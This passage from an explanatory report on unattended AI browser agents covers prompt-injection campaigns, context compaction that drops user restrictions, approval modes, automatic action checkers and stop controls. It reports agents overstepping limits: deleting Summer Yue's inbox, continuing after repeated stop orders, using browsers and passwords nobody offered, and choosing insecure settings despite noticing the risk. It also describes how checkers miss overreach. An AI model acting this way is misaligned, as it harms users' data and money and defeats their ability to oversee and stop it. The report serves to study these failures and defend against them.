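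But this estimate could be far too low for a particular user. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they missed injections with unusual wording. The archive also leaves out emails, private documents and most social media, where strangers can write directly to a user.

Agents don't visit pages at random, and attackers try to put their pages where agents will find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two real campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. In both, attackers pushed their pages up the search results. One was a payment scam that posed as software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. If an agent searches for a topic that such a page targets, the chance that it opens the page is much higher than one in 124,000.

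Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported other live cases in March 2026. Some pages tried to make agents send money, reveal private information or delete databases. One scam advertisement contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad-checking system, so its findings are better evidence of attackers' intentions than of losses.

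Google scanned several monthly versions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, and reported in April 2026 that the attacks were mostly simple. It found few attempts at data theft and little sign that attackers had adopted the advanced methods researchers had published. However, malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects them to become more common and more sophisticated. As agents get access to more accounts, attackers have more to gain from targeting them.

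### Whether any remaining risk is acceptable

Willison called the 11.2% rate "catastrophic" in August 2025 and struggled to see how releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. The rate has fallen a lot since then, but much of the case against these agents doesn't depend on the exact number. Misclicks are accidents, but an attacker can look for inputs that make the agent fail and use them on many people. If a million users each meet one attack that succeeds 0.3% of the time, about 3,000 will be victims. Some will lose money or private information that they can't get back.

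Willison also doubts that ordinary users can make good decisions about these risks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner add that a model's behavior varies and can't provide the guarantees of a fixed browser rule. They cite earlier research showing that people often miss warnings and get tired of permission requests, so adding more may not help.

The usual reply is that no single defense has to be perfect if several of them limit the damage. People also fall for email scams sometimes, and they manage that risk with spam filters, spending limits and banks that question unusual payments. Anthropic and Google both describe layered defenses that they keep updating. The expected harm depends on how many attacks the agent meets, how many succeed, and what a successful attack can do. A company can help by halving the success rate, but a user may reduce the possible loss far more by removing the agent's access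 to a bank account.

The layers help less when the same attacks get past all of them. If two layers each miss 5% of attacks, 0.25% get past both when the misses are independent, but 5% do when both layers miss the same attacks. This is a concern for defenses inside the product because Anthropic uses the same library of attacks to train its models and to improve its detectors, so a new kind of attack could get past both. Withholding a login doesn't share this weakness, because an agent that isn't signed in to the bank can't transfer money from the account, whatever a page tells it to do.

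The reply is therefore convincing for errands where the worst result is minor, such as the grocery order with a prepaid card. It is much weaker for the user's main email account, which receives password resets and lets strangers send text to the agent. A 0.3% rate is impressive but still too high to justify leaving an agent in that inbox overnight.

Users can also split an errand so that the agent reads less text written by strangers while it has access to an account. For the hotel booking, one run could compare hotels in a signed-out browser and save the results. The user would then choose a hotel, and a second run could sign in to the booking site and open only that hotel's page. That page may still contain reviews by strangers, but far fewer than the agent would read while comparing hotels.

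The second run should be a new conversation, because the old one may still contain injected text, and the user should give it only the hotel's name and dates. Turning off the agent's memory for both runs is also safer. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet about a fictional person, it combined details from earlier conversations and pages on different sites. An agent could similarly repeat a false phone number from a fake bank page weeks later, when the user asks for the bank's number.

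## Harmful mistakes made without an attacker

An agent can do harm even when the user's request is honest and nobody has tampered with the pages it reads. It may wrongly delete a message, share a private file or spend money. Ordinary failures, such as an expired login, mostly leave a task unfinished, but these mistakes change the user's accounts or files. After an unattended run, the user may not find out for hours.

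### Five kinds of unintended action

An agent can depart from the user's wishes in several ways, and one run can combine them:

- It misreads the request. The user asks it to cancel Saturday's grocery delivery, and it cancels the weekly order.
- It does more than the user asked. While downloading an invoice, it also "corrects" the billing address on the supplier's site.
- It presses on when the task has become unsafe or impossible. No hotel costs less than 150 euros, so it books one at 190.
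- It uses access that it found but that nobody offered. A site asks for a login code, and the agent looks for it in an email account that happens to be open.
- It loses an earlier instruction. The user told it not to pay any invoices, and three hours later it pays one.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. An action counts as unintended behavior if it is unsafe, departs from what the user wanted, and follows from harmless instructions and pages. The agent must also have deliberately worked toward the harmful result. Accidentally clicking "Delete" instead of "Save" doesn't count, because such slips should become rarer as agents get better at operating screens.

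The remedy for a harmful mistake depends on its cause. Clearer instructions can keep an agent from misreading a task, but they don't stop it from clicking the wrong button. An agent that misjudges what the user will accept may do more damage as its skills improve, because it is more likely to complete actions the user didn't want.

### Pressing on when the task makes no sense

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested nine models for what they call blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They designed 90 desktop tasks, 30 for each of three patterns of this behavior. An AI judge assessed whether the agent intended the undesired action and whether it fully carried it out. On a sample of 48 runs, the judge agreed with human reviewers about 94% of the time.

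| What the tasks tested | Example | Agent intended the action | Agent carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the context | Share an agenda with colleagues, when the file also contains private notes | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Handling an unclear request | Run the script that tidies a folder, when the folder contains two scripts | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Recognizing a contradictory or impossible goal | Reserve 20,000 GB on a 54 GB disk | 87.4% | 28.9% |
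| All 90 tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Given the two scripts, agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and lost all the files. On other unclear tasks, they made up email addresses and transfer amounts. Agents carried out fewer of the contradictory or impossible tasks, mainly because nearly half could not be done, but a failed attempt could still do damage. When some agents could not reserve the disk space through the normal menus, they tried powerful system commands and left the machine unable to start.

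The smallest models looked safer than they were. Llama 3.2 11B intended the undesired action on 89% of tasks but carried it out on only 18%, because it often couldn't complete the steps. Claude Opus 4 intended it least often, on 63% of tasks, but carried it out on 39%.

Some agents recognized the problem and went ahead anyway, so a warning in an agent's reasoning doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. o4-mini wrote that opening a folder of private files to every user was insecure, named a safer setting, and then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the disk request was unsafe, then continued because the user had asked for it.

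When Shayegani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider safety and context, and to pause and reflect before each step, its rate of intention fell from 63% to 21%. A similar instruction without the pause reduced the share of harmful actions it completed from 39% to 12%.

These percentages are out of date because newer models have replaced all the leading ones in the test. They also don't measure how often the behavior occurs in everyday use, since the researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably triggered it, and each run could last only 15 steps.

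### Harm from ordinary wording

Jones and colleagues started from harmless tasks and searched for small changes in wording that would make an agent do harm. Their software proposed a harm that could plausibly occur during a task and reworded the request slightly. It then ran the agent and revised the wording up to ten times. Other models checked that each request remained realistic, had a safe interpretation and didn't ask for the harm.

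In one case, the user wanted to set up a single restricted account on a computer, but the agent changed the login settings for the whole machine, which made every account easier to attack. Vague requests to clean something up often led agents to delete too much. Jones and colleagues conclude that agents don't reliably take basic precautions, such as preserving data and limiting a change to what the task needs, when the user doesn't mention them.

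For Claude Haiku 4.5, the search found harm from 73% of the starting points on operating-system tasks and 61% on tasks that used several applications. For the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 85% and 87% on a smaller sample. People checked some of the flagged cases and confirmed about 80% of those.

Other agents also caused harm on many of the same requests. The researchers took 117 requests that people had confirmed led to harm with one of the two Claude models and gave each to seven other agents, three times per agent. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the requests led to harm at least once.

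Although the tested models are now old, users can still learn from this to write instructions that leave the agent less to decide. For example, "Clean up my downloads folder" makes the agent decide what counts as clutter. A more specific request would be "List the files in my downloads folder that I haven't opened this year, and don't move or delete anything."

### What newer models do with access they find

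Progress on this problem has been uneven. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, found about as little misaligned behavior overall as in the previous model, but an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings". Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessor on most alignment measures, and in its June card that Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than an Opus model on Anthropic's automated audit.

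Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so these results are also relevant to Fable users. However, the overall scores combine many kinds of behavior, most of them unrelated to browsers. Anthropic has since replaced both models with the versions announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A capable agent can use access that nobody offered it. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes a case from June 2026. He asked Claude Fable 5, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to look through some software components and find out why a page had an unwanted scrollbar, then left his desk. When he came back, the agent opened a window in his regular Firefox and went to the page. Later it opened Safari as well. He hadn't told it to use a browser and had been fairly sure it couldn't control one.

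Willison reports no harm, and the agent was trying to solve the problem he had given it. But his everyday browser could have contained login sessions for his email or bank. A separate browser profile wouldn't have kept those sessions out of reach, because the agent could run commands on the computer and open other browsers. To keep such an agent away from everyday logins, the user has to run it under a separate user account or on a separate computer.

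The coding assistant made a similar mistake when it couldn't find its configuration file and exposed live passwords. Both agents met an obstacle and used whatever they could access, which by chance was a test page in one case and a password in the other.

### How an instruction disappears during a run

In a long run, the agent can also break a rule that it followed for hours. Suppose the user asks an agent to download the month's invoices from 20 suppliers and adds, "Don't pay anything." The instruction can disappear like this:

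1. At the start, the context contains the request and the restriction. The agent ignores the "Pay now" buttons it comes across.
2. Each supplier's site adds several pages of text or screenshots. By the twelfth supplier, the context is nearly full.
3. The harness starts compaction by asking a model to summarize the work so far. The summary lists the finished suppliers, the folder with the invoices and the next site to visit. It leaves out "Don't pay anything."
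4. The harness removes the original messages and continues with the summary.
5. The fourteenth supplier's site shows an overdue invoice next to a payment button. Nothing in the context now forbids paying, and the agent clicks it.

Restrictions seem especially easy to lose when a model summarizes the conversation. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suggest that the model includes what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a restriction, though not correctly. Lost restrictions are also hard to recover because they usually exist only in the conversation, whereas the agent can find a missing price by reopening the web page.

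### The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email

The best-known case of a lost instruction happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence group. OpenClaw had worked well on a small test inbox, and she then used it on her real one. According to her account, which Willison (2026) republished on 23 February, she asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

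The real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction. Yue says the agent lost her original instruction at that point. It began deleting email with typed commands, without using a browser. One command, which an attached note called the "nuclear option", was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't already on a list of messages to keep.

Yue was away from the computer and tried to stop the agent by messaging it from her phone. She asked what was going on at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued and later wrote that it planned to keep looping until everything old was gone. She had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent to stop it.

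An OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of a Meta AI director's emails, according to *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Fortune (2026) also covered the case and quoted the director's post.

Compaction is a good explanation for the first deletions, but it rests on Yue's own diagnosis. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had removed all the ones she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after three new, clear orders to stop. That was a separate failure, in the controls for stopping a run.

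Yue had first run a trial on a test inbox, but the inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the trial couldn't reveal the problem. A trial for a long task needs to fill the context at least once.

### Experiments on lost instructions

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on Yue's case. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had an inbox and tools to list, read and delete messages. It was instructed to suggest deletions but not delete anything until told to. Compaction took place after 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The researchers then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletion.

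The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterward it deleted email without approval in 30 of them. The restriction against doing so survived in only 25 of the summaries. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the restriction (about 37%), compared with 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%).

When the researchers repeated the restriction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining 13 suggest that the summary can also cause harm in another way. In at least one session, it had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam, so the agent received both the restriction and a wrong description of its task.

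*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models with nine rules, including a $100 spending limit and a ban on emailing people outside the company. After some unrelated work, the agent received a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while the rule was in the full context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs on average. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1.

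Two of Chen's checks are strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke no rules in a long context that hadn't been compacted, so length alone wasn't the cause. Given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and the rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back. GLM-5.1 did well in the main test because of its own summaries. When it was given summaries written by DeepSeek's model instead, it broke rules in 53% of runs on a subset of the tasks.

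Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organization, such as the spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number. Training already teaches models to respect the general norms. A user's own restrictions are mostly particular to that user, and a model can't learn in training that a certain household spends at most 100 euros on groceries.

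Salle and colleagues examined longer runs, in which agents rebuilt a computer program under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth about two. Each summary is based on the previous one, so an omitted rule doesn't come back. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex about 2.7, although the harness included an explicit instruction to keep constraints.

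The loss of rules often didn't show in the results. More frequent compaction didn't measurably change the scores of the two models with the largest contexts. A user who checks only whether the invoices arrived would also miss that the agent had stopped following a rule. The cheating began before the first compaction, so the experiment didn't show that lost rules caused it.

| Experiment | What the researchers examined | Result |
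|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 100 sessions with one model | Unapproved deletions rose from 0 to 30 sessions after compaction |
| Wang and colleagues, planted instructions | 15 instructions added to long conversations | Summaries kept 17% on average |
| Chen | Nine rules, seven models | Violations rose from 0% to 30% of runs |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | 269 user instructions in 44 coding sessions | The next summary kept 81% |

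The two retention figures, 17% and 81%, come from different test conditions. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models, and two of their three sets of conversations were made by joining separate ones, so the planted instruction was often unrelated to the text around it. Salle and colleagues used real Claude Code sessions, and more than a third of the instructions described what to build, which summaries rarely omit. The higher figure is probably closer to what users of leading products experience.

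But the instructions that matter most here fared worse than the 81% average. In the real sessions, summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. So even with a good product, a "don't touch" instruction may have about a one in three chance of being lost at the first compaction.

None of these experiments tested a browser agent in real accounts. The mechanism should be the same there, and screenshots and long pages can fill the context window quickly.

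### Mistakes that carry over into later runs

If every task starts with a fresh context, a mistake usually ends with the run. Products that carry context from one task to the next can preserve a wrong assumption as well as a useful preference. Dispatch, for example, uses a single thread that never resets, and Anthropic says there is no way to start another. The thread grows for as long as the user keeps it, so an instruction from the first week may have to survive many compactions.

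Saved memory can carry a mistake into later orders. Suppose the supermarket has no oat milk, so the agent substitutes an expensive brand and saves a note that the user prefers it. If mistakes occur independently in 2% of weekly orders, the user can expect about one bad order a year. But a mistake saved as a note may make every later order wrong until someone corrects it. The agent may also treat its own note as something the user said.

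Memory isn't a dependable place for restrictions either. In part of Chen's study, compaction raised violations by 45 percentage points when the rule came from a memory entry, almost as much as when it was an ordinary user instruction. The entry stays in storage, but it no longer affects the agent's actions unless the harness reloads it.

After a run goes wrong, the user should therefore check the saved memory and the instructions of any scheduled task before the next run starts. Telling the agent about the mistake may not be enough, because that correction is also a message in the thread, which a later summary may omit.

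### How often this happens

Yue's case shows that an agent can delete a real inbox against explicit instructions, but not how often this happens, because nobody has published the number of similar runs that ended well. Her job also made the story unusually newsworthy, so a similar loss by someone less prominent might not have been reported publicly.

Case reports also overrepresent harm that people notice. Hundreds of missing emails are obvious, but a wrong answer on a form or a changed privacy setting may go unnoticed for months. Reported cases could therefore be more dramatic than the typical incident and still leave out most incidents.

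The experiments don't fill this gap, since the researchers chose tasks likely to cause trouble. The closest estimate of a natural rate comes from a preliminary step in the study by Jones and colleagues. Before rewording any requests, they ran each of the 66 original tasks five times and kept only those that caused no harm. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 58 tasks remained. If the other eight were dropped because of harm, then at least 8 of the 330 runs (about 2%) caused harm. This rough estimate is for an old model on tasks chosen for their potential risk. Only the providers have the records to measure the rate in everyday use.

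### Making a restriction last

How the user words a restriction makes some difference. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b kept 9% of casually worded instructions in its summaries and 22% of those introduced as an important constraint. Adding that the instruction applied for the rest of the session raised the share only to 24%. Repeating an instruction or giving it late in the conversation also helped, but a user who is away can't repeat it.

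Splitting the work into shorter runs is more useful. In the same study, summaries of conversations of about 10,000 tokens kept up to 90% of instructions, far more than summaries of long conversations did. The user could split the 20 suppliers into four runs of five and start each with "Don't pay anything". Some of these runs may finish without compaction.

The best solutions have to come from the companies that make the harness. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, collect the restrictions in a list, and attach the list after each compaction. This preserved more than 90% of the restrictions, and agents then made the choice that followed the restriction 93% to 96% of the time. Chen's version put the rule back after every compaction, which reduced violations to zero in the main test and added only about 47 tokens. Rules in the system message, which many harnesses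 send unchanged with every request, also survived compaction. A product's field for standing instructions may work this way, but users would need to test it before relying on it.

Built-in protections can also have gaps. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Claude asks before permanently deleting files, but this protection doesn't apply when Claude controls the screen. The guide also advises against scheduling tasks that send messages, make purchases or do other things that are hard to undo.

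It is safer to make the forbidden action impossible, as with removing the saved card before the grocery order. If the connector to Yue's inbox had been able to read messages but not delete them, the agent could still have suggested what to remove.

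## Approving, watching and stopping a run from a distance

Some tasks require access that could do harm. For example, an agent that can submit an order can also submit the wrong one. For these tasks, the user or software has to check the agent's actions before they take effect, and someone has to be able to stop the run. Both are harder when the user is away, because an agent that asks a question has to wait for the answer, and it may keep working for a long time before the user reads an alert.

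### Claude's three approval modes

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, which the user chooses from a menu beside the message box.

In manual mode, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. In an older version of the side panel, Claude first proposes a plan that lists the websites and the approach. After the user approves it, Claude asks again only for sensitive actions or websites outside the plan. A single approval at the start suits someone who is about to leave, but Anthropic is replacing that panel with one that has no plan to approve.

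In automatic mode, the default in the new panel, a software check reviews each action and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the check keeps blocking actions, Claude goes back to asking about every step, so an unattended run would stop there. In skip mode, Claude doesn't ask and no software checks its actions.

Anthropic also lists limits that apply in every mode. For example, Claude needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information, and it isn't allowed to make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete messages. These limits are hard to reconcile with a mode in which Claude never asks. Anthropic's safety guide for Cowork recommends manual mode for purchases, which implies that Claude can sometimes make them, so the ban may not protect a saved card.

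Automatic mode has gaps too. Anthropic doesn't screen connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. A run also has less protection than its mode suggests if it falls back on controlling the whole screen. Claude then asks before using each app, but the protection against deleting files doesn't apply, and clicking a link in an approved app can open one that the user never approved.

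### Where other agents ask

Gemini Spark asks before each browsing task and hands control back to the user before payments, Digital Trends reported in July. Google also aims to have Gemini in Chrome ask before it changes the user's data, schedules events or opens sites with highly sensitive health or financial information. Under these rules, an agent could fill a supermarket basket overnight, but the user would have to complete the payment in the morning.

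Perplexity's Comet had far fewer controls at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents from public information and correspondence with developers. It reported that Comet didn't ask for approval once the user had started a task, and that the user couldn't easily steer it until it finished. The index covers the period up to 31 December 2025, so Comet may have changed since. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Perplexity on the weaknesses of confirmation prompts, but this isn't evidence that Comet now asks for approval. A user can check by giving Comet a harmless form to submit.

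A setting's name can also be misleading. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When they set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no way to approve or refuse actions in the remote browser. OpenAI's newer cloud browser asks before bookings and payments.

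| Setting | When the agent asks | Likely result when the user is away |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, manual | Before each action, unless the user has allowed the whole site | Stops almost immediately |
| Claude, automatic | When the check blocks an action and Claude finds no safer way | Mostly continues |
| Claude, skip | Never, apart from the limits that Anthropic lists for every mode | Continues unchecked |
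| Gemini Spark | Before each browsing task, and at payments | Stops at the start or at the checkout |
| Comet, end of 2025 | No approval requests found | Continues to the end |

### How automatic screening works

Claude in Chrome uses the same screening mechanism as Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works there:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files in the user's project.
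2. For other actions, a model gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the verdict is to block, the model considers the action again and reasons about it at length. It often clears the action at this stage.
4. If the model still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If there is no way to ask, it ends the run.

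The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the checker's decision, and instructions planted in a file don't reach it. The check in Chrome can also use the latest screenshot, so the results for Claude Code only roughly indicate how well the Chrome check works.

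On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the full check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a run of 300 harmless actions would have about one false block, which usually means a retry. The quick verdict alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, or about 25 in the same run.

The checker let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It might, for example, take a request to clean something up as permission to delete it permanently, so a precise request helps the checker as well as the agent.

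Anthropic considers the check a large improvement over no approval, but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action. Nobody reviews every action during an unattended run, so the comparison with no approval matters more.

### Why people stop reading the questions

If a user must approve each of a run's 300 actions and takes ten minutes to answer each request, the answers take 50 hours. Asking less often reduces this delay. It also helps prevent what researchers call approval fatigue, where people who get too many requests start to approve them without reading. According to the Singapore report, both Perplexity and Anthropic consider this a core weakness of approving each action.

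Claude Code users accept 93% of approval requests, but this figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. More direct evidence comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

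Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users change with experience. New users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Experienced users seem to watch Claude and step in when needed instead of approving each action. This is reasonable for someone at a desk, but not for someone who can't watch the run, such as a passenger on a plane.

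The median length of these turns was about 45 seconds. In January 2026, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes; the previous autumn, that threshold was under 25 minutes. The data are therefore of little use for understanding how people supervise a run of several hours, and they come from programming rather than browsing.

In 35% of the cases where Claude stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it needed a vague request clarified. It was missing a login or other access in 12%, and asked for approval for an action in only 11%. A user can settle many of these questions beforehand by stating preferences in the task and signing in to the sites.

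Letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox, where it can't affect anything outside, also reduces approval requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Sandboxing helps less with browsing, because actions such as placing an order at a real shop take effect outside the sandbox.

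### An experiment with three ways of approving

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared approval methods in a study of 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, an airport trip and follow-up tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

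One group approved every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions an AI reviewer referred to them. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
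| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The AI reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the users, so a user had approved every one that went through. The group with rules did worst because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. People in all three groups felt highly in control.

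The participants had no money or data at stake, and some may have welcomed the extra help. For example, at least 84% in each group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. The difference between the rules and the AI reviewer was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to show what happens after hundreds of requests. Even so, "ask" looks like a poor choice for an unattended run, because it stops the work and often leads to approval anyway. "Never" is better for anything the errand doesn't need.

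### Whether people notice that something is wrong

Someone who checks on a run also has to recognize mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to supervise a browser agent on three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In another task, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a food order, but the cart contained only two.

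The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A modest benefit could have gone undetected in such a small group. Still, a user who feels sure after a quick look at a summary may be no more likely to be right.

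Studies of other tasks had similar results. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made errors with no visible sign of failure. When people missed these errors, they were often still highly confident, partly because they ran general checks that couldn't reveal them. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) found that many people who watched closely still lost track of whether the agent was running, had stopped or was waiting for them. One participant expected one item in the cart at checkout but found four.

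All these people had the agent's work on a screen in front of them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that software developers oversee agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it live and reviewing the result. Nobody watches an unattended run live, so the limits and the plan have to be better.

### Showing the user the real action

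A careful user can still approve the wrong thing if the request itself is misleading. Agents often describe an action in their own words or copy the label of the button they are about to click. A malicious page can influence both. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, propose that the browser should instead build the request from the action itself:

1. Before the agent submits anything, the browser reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form.
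2. It compares these with the user's original request and raises a warning if, for example, the user never mentioned the recipient.
3. It displays the details on a card in its own interface, which the web page can't alter. The default answer is "Deny".
4. When the form goes out, the browser checks that the recipient and amount still match what the user approved, and cancels the action if they don't.

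The researchers tested this with 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks on pages they made. Attacks succeeded in 78% of runs without approval, 72% with an ordinary confirmation message and none with the card. The agents completed 80% of legitimate tasks without approval and 78% with the card.

In the test, a program played the user and refused every action that had a warning. In one attack, the page swapped the recipient after the approval, so the card had shown nothing suspicious and only the final check stopped the payment. For the other attacks that reached the card, the zero shows only that the card gave a warning, not that real users would press "Deny". Yan's participants read plain, accurate descriptions and still approved 40% of the unrequested actions when asked about each one.

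The card could also warn too often, which would bring back approval fatigue. In the hotel errand, the user gives a limit of 150 euros a night but can't know the exact total beforehand. The method checks whether the user mentioned the amount, so it would probably flag a correct booking too.

### What a phone notification leaves out

A notification usually has room for only a line or two. It may show that the agent needs approval to book a hotel, but not the total price, the cancellation deadline or how the agent chose that hotel. If the user hides the agent's messages from the lock screen for security, the notification shows even less.

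Opening the request doesn't always help the user decide, because some products ask for permission without giving any context (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a request describe the action in plain language, say whether the user can undo it, and give the agent's reason. If nobody answers, the agent should wait, and the request should say so.

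The user can often get better information from the website than from the agent. To check a grocery order, for example, they can open the supermarket's site on their phone and look at the basket.

Notifications also differ in whether the agent waits for a reply. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent takes an irreversible step before it asks, the user has been notified but has no control. No alert arrives if neither the agent nor the harness detects a problem.

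### How a stop takes effect

When a user presses "stop" on a phone, the message first has to reach the harness. It may not arrive if the phone has no signal, the provider's service is down or a self-hosted computer has lost its connection.

The harness then has to act on the stop command. Some software passes the word "stop" to the model as another message, and the model may continue, as it did when OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested this with agents partway through checking a server. When a notice to halt appeared in the conversation, two OpenAI models acknowledged it but carried on in all 20 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs in a later test.

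In another test with six models, only 23% of runs stopped when the model decided whether to stop. When the harness ended the loop itself, all 120 runs stopped. The models are old, and the stop notice looked like an automated message from a server, so current agents may obey their users more often. Users should still press the product's stop button instead of typing an order, and test the button once on a harmless task. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop only 20 of the 30 agents they studied.

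Refusing a single request also does not stop the run. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. A user who objects to the purpose of an action, and not just its method, should therefore stop the agent.

Even an immediate stop prevents only further actions. If the agent has already submitted an order, the shop will continue to process it. According to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*, for example, deleting an order from Google's list of purchases doesn't cancel it or stop the delivery, and the user has to contact the merchant. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues more generally that no single party controls every place where a stop to an AI agent has to take effect.

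### Pausing, closing and signing out

Pausing the agent, closing the browser and ending its login sessions stop different things.

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing or stopping the agent | New actions in that run | Submitted orders, open login sessions and later scheduled runs |
| Closing the browser or the computer | Work in that browser | Work on the provider's servers |
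| Ending a site's login sessions | The agent's access to that account through the browser | Access to other accounts, and connectors with their own permission |
| Pausing the schedule | Future runs | A run that has already started |

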